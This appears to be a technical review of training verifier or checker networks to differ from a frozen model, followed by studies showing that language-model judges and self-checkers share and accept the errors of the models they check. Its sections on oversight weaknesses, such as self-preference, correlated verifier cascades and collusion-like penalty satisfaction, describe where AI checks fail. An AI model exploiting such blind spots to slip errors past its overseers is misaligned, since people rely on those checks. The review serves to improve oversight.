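A penalty on errors alone adds $c$ to the loss only when both models are wrong. A checker error then adds 1 to the loss where the fixed model is right and $1+c$ where it's wrong. With two answers and complete labels, setting $c=2$ makes errors of the second kind count three times as much as the first. A disagreement bonus of 0.5 gives the same ratio, so the same checker would minimize both losses. But no value of $c$ can give a false alarm a lower loss than a correct answer, and the penalty has no effect on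 examples without labels.

Yunis similarly objects that NCL encourages disagreement even when the label is correct. He instead multiplies the ordinary loss by $1+\gamma(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the earlier model gave to the correct word and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $\gamma=1$, a word has a weight of 1.1 if the earlier model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 1.9 if the earlier model gave it 0.1. He then rescales the weights within each text. The new model learns more from the earlier model's mistakes but is not rewarded for contradicting its correct predictions.

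A penalty on errors may also need less detailed labels. If the checker only has to classify each output as right or wrong, it can be trained on the fixed model's answers marked as right or wrong. If the checker has to produce its own answer and there are more than two possibilities, a mark of "wrong" doesn't show which answer it should have given.

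## Experiments that train a network to differ from a frozen one

The arithmetic above predicts that a network trained to differ from a fixed model will become less accurate by itself. Several experiments come close to testing this, although none trained a checker. Most of the researchers wanted a classifier that still works when the test data differ from the training data, or a better ensemble. Their results still give some idea of how much accuracy the new network loses, and one also shows how many errors it still shares with the fixed model.

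### Training against a known shortcut

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer wanted to stop models from relying on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In one of their data sets, MNLI, the task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Entailment is a good guess when the two sentences share most of their words, so a model can score well by looking for shared words.

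They first train a simple model that can use only the shortcut, and then fix it. Next they train the main model on the loss of the two models' combined prediction. At test time they discard the simple model and use the main one alone. In the simplest version, the combination is a product of experts, which multiplies the two probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\hat p_c\propto p_c\,b_c,$$

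where $b_c$ is the fixed model's probability for class $c$ and $p_c$ is the new model's. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits, so the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the new model's logits is $\hat p-t$. This is joint training, or $\lambda=1$, with one member fixed, except that the ensemble adds the logits instead of averaging them.

With two classes, the size of the gradient depends on the fixed model as follows:

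| Fixed model's probability for the true class | Gradient if the new model gives it 0.5 | Gradient if the new model gives it 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The middle row is the same as ordinary training because an undecided fixed model has no effect on the product. When the fixed model is confident and right, the new model learns almost nothing, which Clark and colleagues acknowledge effectively reduces the amount of training data. When the fixed model is confident and wrong, the gradient stays large even after the new model has the right answer.

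The table gives some of their results. Each cell shows the score on ordinary test data, followed by the score on test data where the shortcut fails. The last column uses a refinement explained below.

| Task | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Learned exponent with entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 84.2 / 62.4 | 83.0 / 67.9 | 84.0 / 66.2 |
| Reading comprehension with misleading sentences | 80.6 / 42.5 | 78.6 / 47.2 | 75.9 / 51.8 |
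| Trivia, with no questions about places in training | 59.3 / 41.2 | 60.0 / 44.4 | 57.7 / 47.8 |

The product of experts improved the second figure by 3 to 6 points and changed the first by -2.0 to +0.7 points. For the sentence pairs, giving more weight to the examples the simple model got wrong did slightly better, at 83.5 and 69.2.

### Compensating for the fixed model

Multiplication correctly combines two sources of evidence that are independent given the label, apart from a correction for how common each class is. Clark and colleagues built a data set that breaks this independence by adding two tokens to each MNLI example. The first token usually named the correct label, and the second indicated whether the first was informative or random. The fixed model could use only the first token, but the new model could use both.

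When the second token indicated that the first was random, the new model should have ignored the first and given the class that token named an average probability of 33%. It gave that class only 22.5%. Training had taught it to subtract the fixed model's expected output from its own, so that the product of the two models' outputs would be correct. This is the classification counterpart of the checker that predicts 14 to balance a fixed model's 26.

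To correct this, they raised the fixed model's probabilities to a power $g(x)$, which the new model learns for each input. On this data set, $g$ was almost exactly 0 when the first token was random and about 1.9 otherwise. The class named by a random token then received a probability of 34.5%, close to the correct value. When the first token was random throughout the test data, accuracy was 63.2% with ordinary training, 71.9% with the plain product and 75.8% with the learned exponent. A model trained without a misleading token reached 78.9%.

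On other data sets, $g$ could fall close to 0 everywhere, which removed the fixed model from training. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the entropy of the fixed model's contribution, which keeps that contribution from becoming uniform. On questions about images, the penalty raised accuracy from 48.7% with the learned exponent alone to 52.1%, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training and 39.9% for the product. However, they chose the penalty's strength using the test sets, so those scores are somewhat optimistic.

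A checker could need a similar exponent. Without one, training would reward it for cancelling the fixed model's predictable errors, even though nobody combines the two outputs afterwards.

### Shared errors with a weak model

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, removed the need to know the shortcut in advance. Their fixed model was TinyBERT, a language model with 4 million parameters, and their main model was BERT-base, which has 110 million. They trained both on the same data and expected TinyBERT, being so small, to learn mainly shortcuts. They then examined 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction in 46% of them, and nearly all of these contained a negative word such as "not" in the second sentence. It had predicted entailment in 51%, and in most of these the two sentences shared many words.

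They tested the result on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but are entailments only half of the time. TinyBERT was right on 99.8% of the entailment half and 0.4% of the other half, so it labeled almost every pair as entailment. We can therefore estimate how BERT would have performed as a checker of TinyBERT's answers. Because HANS has only two possible answers, nearly all of BERT's errors on the entailment half would be false alarms, and nearly all of its errors on the other half would be failures to catch TinyBERT's errors.

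| Training of BERT | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS | Missed errors on HANS | False alarms on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 62.4% | 36.6% | 0.9% |
| Product of experts | 81.4% | 68.8% | 21.8% | 9.4% |
| Product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 67.9% | 29.3% | 2.7% |

We calculated the last two columns from the published accuracies, as shares of all HANS cases, and they should be correct to within about 0.3 points. The published accuracies are averages over six runs and are much less certain. With the product of experts, for instance, the accuracy on each half of HANS had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points.

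Training against TinyBERT removed 14.8 missed errors per 100 cases and added 8.5 false alarms. The mixed loss gives the ordinary cross-entropy a weight of 0.3 and the product a weight of 1, which corresponds to $\lambda=0.77$ in the NCL gradient. The mixed loss removed 7.3 missed errors and added 1.8 false alarms. Both versions are a net improvement even if a missed error is no worse than a false alarm.

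HANS is a favorable test for the method because TinyBERT is wrong on half of the cases. If a fixed model is usually right, there are fewer missed errors to remove and many more opportunities for a false alarm. On MNLI, where TinyBERT was right 67% of the time, BERT's accuracy fell by 3.2 points with the product of experts and 1.2 points with the mixed loss.

Sanh and colleagues also measured the correlation between the two models' losses across examples and found it was lower with the product of experts than with the mixed loss. This measure is close to the error correlation but also depends on how confident the models are.

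The trade-off was less favourable in question answering. With the product of experts, the score on ordinary questions fell from 88.7 to 83.1. On two sets with misleading sentences added, it rose from 54.0 to 54.9 on one and fell from 58.8 to 58.4 on the other. The mixed loss did better than the product of experts on all three sets, scoring 86.5, 56.8 and 61.0. Sanh and colleagues suggest that TinyBERT had picked up some useful information in this task, which the new model shouldn't have avoided entirely.

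### A stronger fixed model

When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a model ten times as large (41.4 million parameters), the main model's accuracy fell to 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing among the three labels. On HANS, it was right on 97% of the pairs without entailment but only 3% of those with it.

A short calculation shows why a better partner is a problem. A flexible enough model trained on the product will make the product match the true probabilities, $P(c\mid x)$. Its own output must then satisfy

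$$p_c\propto\frac{P(c\mid x)}{b_c}.$$

Suppose the first of two classes is correct 90% of the time for some kind of input. If the fixed model gives that class a probability of 0.9, the ratio of true to predicted probability is the same for both classes. The new model then has nothing to correct, so its best output is 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. If the fixed model is overconfident and gives the class 0.95, the new model's best output is about 0.32, so it favours the less likely class.

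Sanh and colleagues explain the collapse through the gradients. A stronger fixed model is confident and right on more examples, and these contribute little to training. The few examples on which it is confident and wrong then have a large influence. The new model learns these exceptions and forgets the pattern that most examples follow.

This is a serious warning for anyone training a checker this way, because the fixed model will often be strong, and the successful experiments in this line of work used partners much weaker than the new network. Keeping some weight on the checker's own loss should limit the damage, as the mixed loss did with TinyBERT, but at $\lambda=1$ the damage would occur however flexible the checker is.

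### Rewarding disagreement without labels

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, reward disagreement only on data unlike the training set. Their method, D-BAT, trains a first model in the ordinary way and fixes it. The second model minimises its loss on the labelled training data plus a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, on agreement with the first model on unlabelled data from elsewhere. For two classes, the penalty on one unlabelled input is

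$$A=-\ln\big[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big],$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities for the first class. The bracket is the chance that labels drawn independently from the two models would differ. If the first model gives the class 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the second model also gives it 0.9, and 0.20 when the second model gives it 0.1.

Pagliardini and colleagues initially considered training both models at once, but found this unstable. In their example, the first model recognises a crowned crane by one simple feature. If the unlabelled images include another animal with that feature, the second model must rely on something else, such as the crane's beak or red throat, to disagree with the first on those images.

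Applying the penalty to unlabelled data avoids the conflict between accuracy and diversity on the training data, where both models should be right. But the penalty treats useful and harmful disagreements on the unlabelled data the same. Suppose there are two classes, and the first model uses a shortcut that fails on some fraction of the unlabelled inputs.

| Unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut fails | Disagreement if the second model is always right | Accuracy if the second model always disagrees |
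|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

The largest possible disagreement leads to the right answers only in the first row. In the last row, a second model that minimised the penalty completely would be wrong on 90% of these inputs. Having to fit the training data restrains the second model, but only to the extent that the unlabelled inputs resemble that data.

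Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found this kind of sensitivity when they reassessed D-BAT and a related method. Each method worked best with a particular distribution of unlabelled data and could do much worse with others. Diversification alone wasn't enough to perform well on shifted data, and training more diverse models didn't solve these problems in practice.

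The natural unlabelled data for a checker are new inputs to the fixed model. A good fixed model is right on most of them, which is the unfavourable end of the table. Choosing unusual inputs instead would produce alarms on unfamiliar cases, whether or not the fixed model's answers were wrong. These alarms could be useful warnings, but raising them is a different task from finding errors.

The theory behind D-BAT also suggests a way to estimate how badly a frozen model might perform on new data. Suppose at least one of the models that fit the training data as well as possible is also right on the new data. The frozen model's error rate on the new data then can't exceed its largest disagreement with any of those models. If the model that differs most disagrees with it on 30% of new inputs, the frozen model is wrong on at most 30%. This limits the overall error rate but doesn't identify which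 outputs are wrong. In practice, training only approximates the model that disagrees most, so the estimate could be too low.

### Language models trained in sequence

Yunis ran the closest test of NCL itself with fixed partners. He trained six small language models in sequence on BabiStories, a set of stories in simple language. At each training step, he picked one earlier model at random as the fixed partner. He then averaged the six models' probabilities and tested the ensemble on Simple English Wikipedia, which has a similar vocabulary but different topics. The table gives the average cross-entropy over five repetitions, where lower is better.

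| Ensemble of six models | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Independent training | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| NCL, Jensen-Shannon divergence | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| NCL, squared difference of all probabilities | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| NCL, difference on the correct word only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
| More weight on earlier models' errors | 7.66 ± 0.01 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric version of the KL divergence. None of the differences from independent training is significant, even though Yunis tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 10 and reported the best setting for each method. Using the label or giving more weight to errors helped at most slightly.

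He suspects that the methods fail because they treat different predictions the same whether they are right or wrong, so the benefit and harm roughly cancel. This fits his objection that NCL rewards disagreement even where the label is right. The test may instead have been too hard for these models. If he used natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 7.68 is what a model would get by assigning equal probability to about 2,200 tokens. Models this uncertain have little knowledge to add to one another's.

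These scores also measure only the ensemble, so NCL could have made each new model less accurate while increasing its diversity by a similar amount, or it could have changed neither. The difference matters for a checker because only the first case would change its missed errors and false alarms.

### Different features and different errors

Several recent methods compare the networks' internal features instead of their outputs. Yunis gives the clearest demonstration of what this can achieve, using an artificial task in which every example joins a picture of a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half alone determines the class. An ordinary network used only the digit. When Yunis swapped the digits but kept the photographs, the network was wrong almost every time.

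He then trained a series of networks and prevented each one from using the strongest directions in the weights of all the earlier ones, which were fixed. Later networks came to rely on the photographs, and exchanging the photographs raised their error rate above 70%. Their error on ordinary validation data also rose, because cars and trucks are harder to tell apart than the 0 and 1 that the earlier networks had used.

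The same method gave almost no improvement on larger image networks. Yunis replaced it with a penalty on the similarity between the new network's features and those of an earlier one. He tested the ensembles by training a simple classifier on their features to recognize a new set of 100 image classes. Accuracy rose from 29.8% with independently trained networks to 35.7% with the penalty.

This penalty brought no improvement with language models. The models' features became less similar, but the gradients of their prediction losses stayed almost as similar as before. Yunis concludes that the new models satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much. The result resembles learner collusion.

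Abdullayev, Devanne and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles*, also based their penalty on features, because their networks made almost no training errors to base one on. On most of their data sets, the networks classified every training example correctly. Their loss gives equal weight to cross-entropy and to the cosine similarity between the new network's features and those of each earlier, fixed network.

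Abdullayev and colleagues tested this on 128 sets of time series, such as sensor readings and medical recordings. Four networks trained in sequence averaged 85.0% accuracy, significantly better than four independent networks and about as good as five. With two networks, one new and one fixed, the improvement was marginal. They suggest that two independent networks already differ enough, and that overlap becomes a problem only as the ensemble grows.

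The penalty increased the Fréchet Inception Distance between the two networks' features on 90 of the data sets and reduced it on 32. This distance compares the overall distributions of the two sets of features. A large distance doesn't imply that the networks make different errors, since two networks can represent the same decision in different ways.

In *Decoupled Complementary Spectral–Spatial Learning for Background Representation Enhancement in Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection*, Jin, Zhu and Guo (2025) train a network they call a "rebellious student". The task is to find unusual objects, such as a vehicle in a field, in images that record many wavelengths of light for each pixel. A first network learns patterns across the wavelengths and is then frozen as the teacher. The student learns spatial patterns, and its loss penalises features that resemble the teacher's.

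One term of this loss is lowest when the student's features point in exactly the opposite direction to the teacher's, so the student could minimise it by copying the teacher's features and reversing every sign. Two other terms prevent this useless solution. One penalises any linear relationship between the two sets of features, positive or negative, and would be large for a reversed copy. The other requires a decoder to reconstruct the original image from the sum of the two sets, but with a reversed copy that sum would be zero and contain no information about the image. NCL's penalty on a checker has no comparable terms, and at $\lambda=1$ its solution is exactly a reversed copy of the fixed model's error.

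On a benchmark of 100 scenes, Jin and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an unusual pixel gets a higher score than an ordinary one. With the first 50 wavelength bands, adding the student to the teacher's method raised the area from 0.9941 to 0.9953. With 100 or 200 bands, it rose by about 0.001. These small gains can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the student also adds spatial information that the teacher largely lacks.

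With 50 bands, the method multiplies the two networks' anomaly scores. A pixel stands out only if both scores are high, which suppresses false alarms. A checker that raises an alarm whenever it disagrees with the fixed model catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The same degree of diversity can therefore help or harm, depending on how we combine the two outputs.

### Changing the target in boosting

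In boosting, too, each new learner adapts to earlier ones that no longer change, normally by fitting the error they have left. *Reducing Learner Redundancy in Boosting via Residual Orthogonalization* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) alters that target instead of adding a penalty. It treats each learner's predictions on the training set as a vector and removes from the remaining error any part that lies along the main directions of the earlier predictions.

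Suppose the remaining error is the vector (3, 4) and the earlier predictions lie along the first axis. The new learner's target is then (0, 4). Fitting this target perfectly reduces the squared error from 25 to 9. The error that remains lies along the first axis, and only a later change in the weights of the earlier learners can remove it. Su and colleagues choose the final weights on held-out data, with a penalty on the covariance between learners.

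Su and colleagues also work out when the altered target is easier to learn. With $n$ training examples, removing $k$ directions removes a fraction $k/n$ of purely random noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves only if the method removes a smaller fraction of the signal. With 1,000 examples and 10 directions, it must remove less than 1% of the signal. The calculation assumes that the directions don't depend on the noise, which they say is not generally true in boosting because the earlier learners were fitted to the same noisy labels.

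Their method had the best or tied-best accuracy on nine of ten classification data sets. On Madelon, an artificial data set with 500 features, its accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 86.8% for the best of seven established methods after tuning. The altered target explains only part of this lead. Accuracy was 91.6% with the new weighting alone and 92.9% with the altered target alone.

Like a boosted learner, a checker has to predict where an earlier model is wrong, and it could miss some of those errors if it avoids everything that model already represents. For example, if a fixed model's predictions are all 10% too high, its error is proportional to its output. The projection would remove that error from the target completely, so a checker trained on what was left would never learn that the model overestimates.

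## How often language-model checkers share the errors of the model they check

The maximum possible gain from a diversity penalty depends on how often a checker and the model it checks already fail together. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured this overlap in language models not trained to differ. They found that it was large and tended to be larger among better models.

### Agreement between models that are both wrong

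In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. If a checker flags an answer whenever its own answer differs from that of the model it checks, this rate is the share of joint errors that the checker misses.

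When two models on the Helm leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, on average across 71 models. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than whether the same company made both models. A regression predicts 74% agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, while sharing a company adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face questions, the same increase in both models' accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company adds 7 and a shared architecture adds 8.

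This measure ignores how often two models fail on the same question in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use one that includes it:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models pick the same option when each draws its answer from its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same quantity for two independent models that have the same accuracies as the first two and spread their wrong answers evenly. Two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree by chance on $0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3\%$ of them. If they agree on 75%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28.

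Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity between models rose strongly with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

They also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was right less often on the multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). But an average mark doesn't show whether a judge accepted more of a similar model's wrong answers or rejected fewer of its right ones.

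### Models that check their own answers

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated these two possibilities using questions about medical images. Six open models that process images and text answered questions from five data sets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, and on average the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

A lenient checker accepts other models' errors as well as its own, so Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without being told which model had produced them. They fitted a regression to the 122,364 judgments to adjust for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how plausible each model's errors were. The remaining effect is an odds ratio, which is the odds that a checker accepts its own wrong answers divided by the odds that it accepts other models' wrong answers.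 The odds are the probability of accepting divided by the probability of rejecting.

The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B, and all six were significantly above 1. If a checker accepts half of other models' wrong answers, a ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 70% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means it accepts 90%.

Part of this is the models' general preference for their own answers. In a smaller sample balanced between right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, by 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 points for right ones. The 7.1-point difference between these gaps is significant on average, but on the odds scale it wasn't significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests. A general preference makes the models miss more errors but also raise fewer false alarms, and a stricter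 threshold for acceptance could offset it without retraining.

### Ten judges worth three or four

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. Their main panel had ten judges, from five open models with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the mean error correlation was 0.21. The ten judges are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of members.

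Stronger judges were more accurate, but their remaining errors overlapped more. The table compares four panels on the same 400 pairs.

| Judges | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The six leading models and five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

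A leading model and an open one had an average error correlation of only 0.07, but using a weaker checker to reduce shared errors usually adds many false alarms. Suppose a model and its checker are both 92% accurate and have an error correlation of 0.56. The formula for missed errors then implies 4.8 missed errors and 3.2 false alarms per 100 cases. Replacing the checker with one that is 66% accurate and has a correlation of 0.07 reduces missed errors to 3.6 but raises false alarms to 30, which is about 24 more false alarms for each additional error caught.

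The low correlation also makes the weaker checker look more independent than it is. Even if it shared all of the fixed model's errors, the correlation could not exceed 0.41, because most of its errors would still fall on cases the fixed model gets right.

### Why repeating one checker stops helping

Developers sometimes run several checks in a row and return an answer only if every check accepts it. If each check independently accepted 30% of wrong answers, only 0.24% would pass five checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* replaces the fixed 30% with a probability $\alpha$ that varies from one error to another. The share of wrong answers that pass $k$ checks is then the average of $\alpha^k$, written $m_k$. If a fraction $p_0$ of all answers are right, and right answers always pass, the share of returned answers that are right is

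$$r_k=\frac{p_0}{p_0+(1-p_0)\,m_k}.$$

Errors that pass the first check mostly have a high $\alpha$, so they are more likely to pass the second check too. The table shows the effect when half of the answers are right, a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3.

| Checks | Returned answers that are right, if checks are independent | If verdicts are correlated |
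|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

In this example the share of right answers still approaches 100%, but slowly. But if the checker always accepts some fraction $q$ of the errors, $m_k$ can't fall below $q$ however many checks there are, so the share can't exceed $p_0/(p_0+(1-p_0)q)$. With $p_0=0.5$ and $q=0.1$, the limit is 91%.

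Extra checks can make results worse if the checker sometimes rejects right answers. In one worked example, a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of returned answers that are right peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty. By then the checks have rejected most of the right answers, but the wrong answers that almost always pass are still there.

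### Measuring the correlation from logs

The paper also describes how to estimate the correlation between verdicts from a log of acceptances and rejections:

1. Collect wrong answers that the fixed model itself produced, on questions with known answers.
2. Run the checker at least twice on each one, with random sampling switched on so that its verdict can vary.
3. Let $m_1$ be the share of verdicts that accept and $m_2$ the share of wrong answers that two checks both accept. The correlation is $(m_2-m_1^2)/(m_1-m_1^2)$.

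For example, a checker might accept 300 of 1,000 wrong answers in each of two rounds, and 153 of them both times. If its verdicts were independent, it would accept about 90 both times. The correlation is $(0.153-0.09)/(0.3-0.09)=0.3$. This is the correlation between the checker's two verdicts on the same wrong answer, which differs from the error correlation between the fixed model and the checker. It shows whether running the same checker again would add much.

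Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation but not the ceiling. A simulation compared two cases, in which 10% of errors passed each check with a probability of 1 or 0.97. The first case has a ceiling of 91% and the second has none, but their logs looked nearly identical with five verdicts per error and became clearly different only with 50. The method has been tried only on simulated data.

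The wrong answers should also come from many different questions. Xin (2026, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*) studied programs that compare a model's mathematical answers with a reference answer. Across eight answers to the same problem, the programs' errors had a correlation of 0.53, which makes the eight equivalent to only 1.7 independent answers. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and above 0.6 for intervals and square roots. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problems.

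### Another model family

Using a checker from another model family is the simplest alternative to retraining. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of questions. They measured the gain in accuracy when one model keeps producing answers until another accepts one. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the first model's ordinary accuracy. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and its checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 22 points.

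The gain from checking was largest with a checker from another family, smaller with one from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. It also fell as the two models' answers became more alike. More accurate models accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

Part of this advantage may arise because a strong model's partners from other families are often weaker than it is. Weaker models leave more room for improvement and tend to make more obvious errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily when they came from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. GPT-5 caught fewer of Gemini's errors than of its own, so a checker from another family isn't always better.

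Hossain and colleagues found no advantage in choosing leading judges from different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the Gemini models. Retraining one open model with a different random seed didn't help much either. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, above the average of 0.24 between different models.

### Another kind of judge

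A judge that works differently might make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this in September and October 2026 by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models that reason before giving a verdict. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. The comparison used human ratings of essays, dialogues and other texts.

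They selected 84 of each decision model's most confident errors on graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected from independent errors. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. These cases were chosen to be extreme, but the overlap across all of Jev's errors was also higher than independent errors would produce, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets and by 9 points on the other.

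Combining the two kinds of judge therefore added little accuracy. When the decision model answered first and passed its uncertain cases to one of these three language models, accuracy rose at most 2.7 points above the best single judge, even with the uncertainty threshold chosen on the test data. The main benefit was lower cost.

### Other evidence

Missed errors fell most when Jin and colleagues changed what the checker had to look for. They first tried hiding the proposed answer and having the same model answer the question again. Of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt corrected 8%, repeated essentially the same error in 76% and made a different or unclear error in the rest.

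Their own method, MirageCheck, rechecks answers that the model has accepted. It also begins with a second attempt, but uses any difference between the two answers to write a narrower question, such as which side of the image a finding is on. The model then answers that question from the image without seeing either earlier answer. MirageCheck rejects the original answer if this new answer doesn't support it.

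The table averages six models and five data sets. We calculated the last column from the published averages.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the proposed answer directly | 73% | 16% |
| Answer again without seeing it, then compare | 90% | 5% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 38% |

MirageCheck misses far fewer errors but raises more than twice as many false alarms. It is stricter, but also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates doubles, from 11 percentage points to 22, without any change to the model's parameters.

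### Which shared errors a penalty could remove

A penalty changes how a checker fits its training data, so it can correct a shared error only if the checker's input contains enough information to get the case right and the training label is correct.

Some of the errors in the medical study seem to meet the first condition. Other models, given the same image and question, rejected wrong answers that the model that gave them accepted. In another test, Jin and colleagues asked whether the centre of a marked region was in the left or right half of an image, or the upper or lower half, and supplied the coordinate that gave the answer. Only 60% of the checkers' clear verdicts were right, compared with 55% without the coordinate. These checkers failed to use information they had, and training might improve that. But a penalty would have to make the checker less similar to the model it checks without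 making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call a challenging open problem.

Wrong labels can make independent errors look shared. Suppose two judges choose between two responses, each is truly wrong on 4% of pairs, and their errors are independent. If a random 4% of the labels are also wrong, each judge appears to be wrong on 7.7% of pairs, and their measured error correlation is 0.46. This correlation is within the range Hossain and colleagues found for leading models.

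In this example, half of the fixed model's apparent errors are right answers with wrong labels. A penalty that gives those cases extra weight would train the checker to object to right answers. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels and found that reversing up to 10% of the labels raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. However, they ran that test on the ten open judges, whose real errors are far more common than label errors. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of marked steps from mathematical solutions.

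Labels can also be matters of opinion. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed. On one set of essays, nearly half of the labels were midway between two levels before rounding. The Decider's ratings of these essays averaged 0.46 levels too low when Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the labels up, but were almost exactly right on average when they rounded down.

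A penalty also cannot supply information that the input lacks, such as a rating convention that the human raters knew but the models were never given. Suppose that, given the information available to two models, one answer is right 80% of the time. Both should choose it, and both will be wrong in the other 20% of cases. A checker pushed towards the opposite answer would catch all of those errors but raise a false alarm in the remaining 80% of cases.

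None of these studies measured how many shared errors each cause produced. A developer could estimate this by having experts recheck the labels on a sample of shared errors, then giving the checker more evidence on the cases whose labels were correct. Errors that disappear with the new evidence probably came from missing information. If the original input contained enough for an expert to answer correctly, better training of the checker, with or without a penalty, might remove the error.
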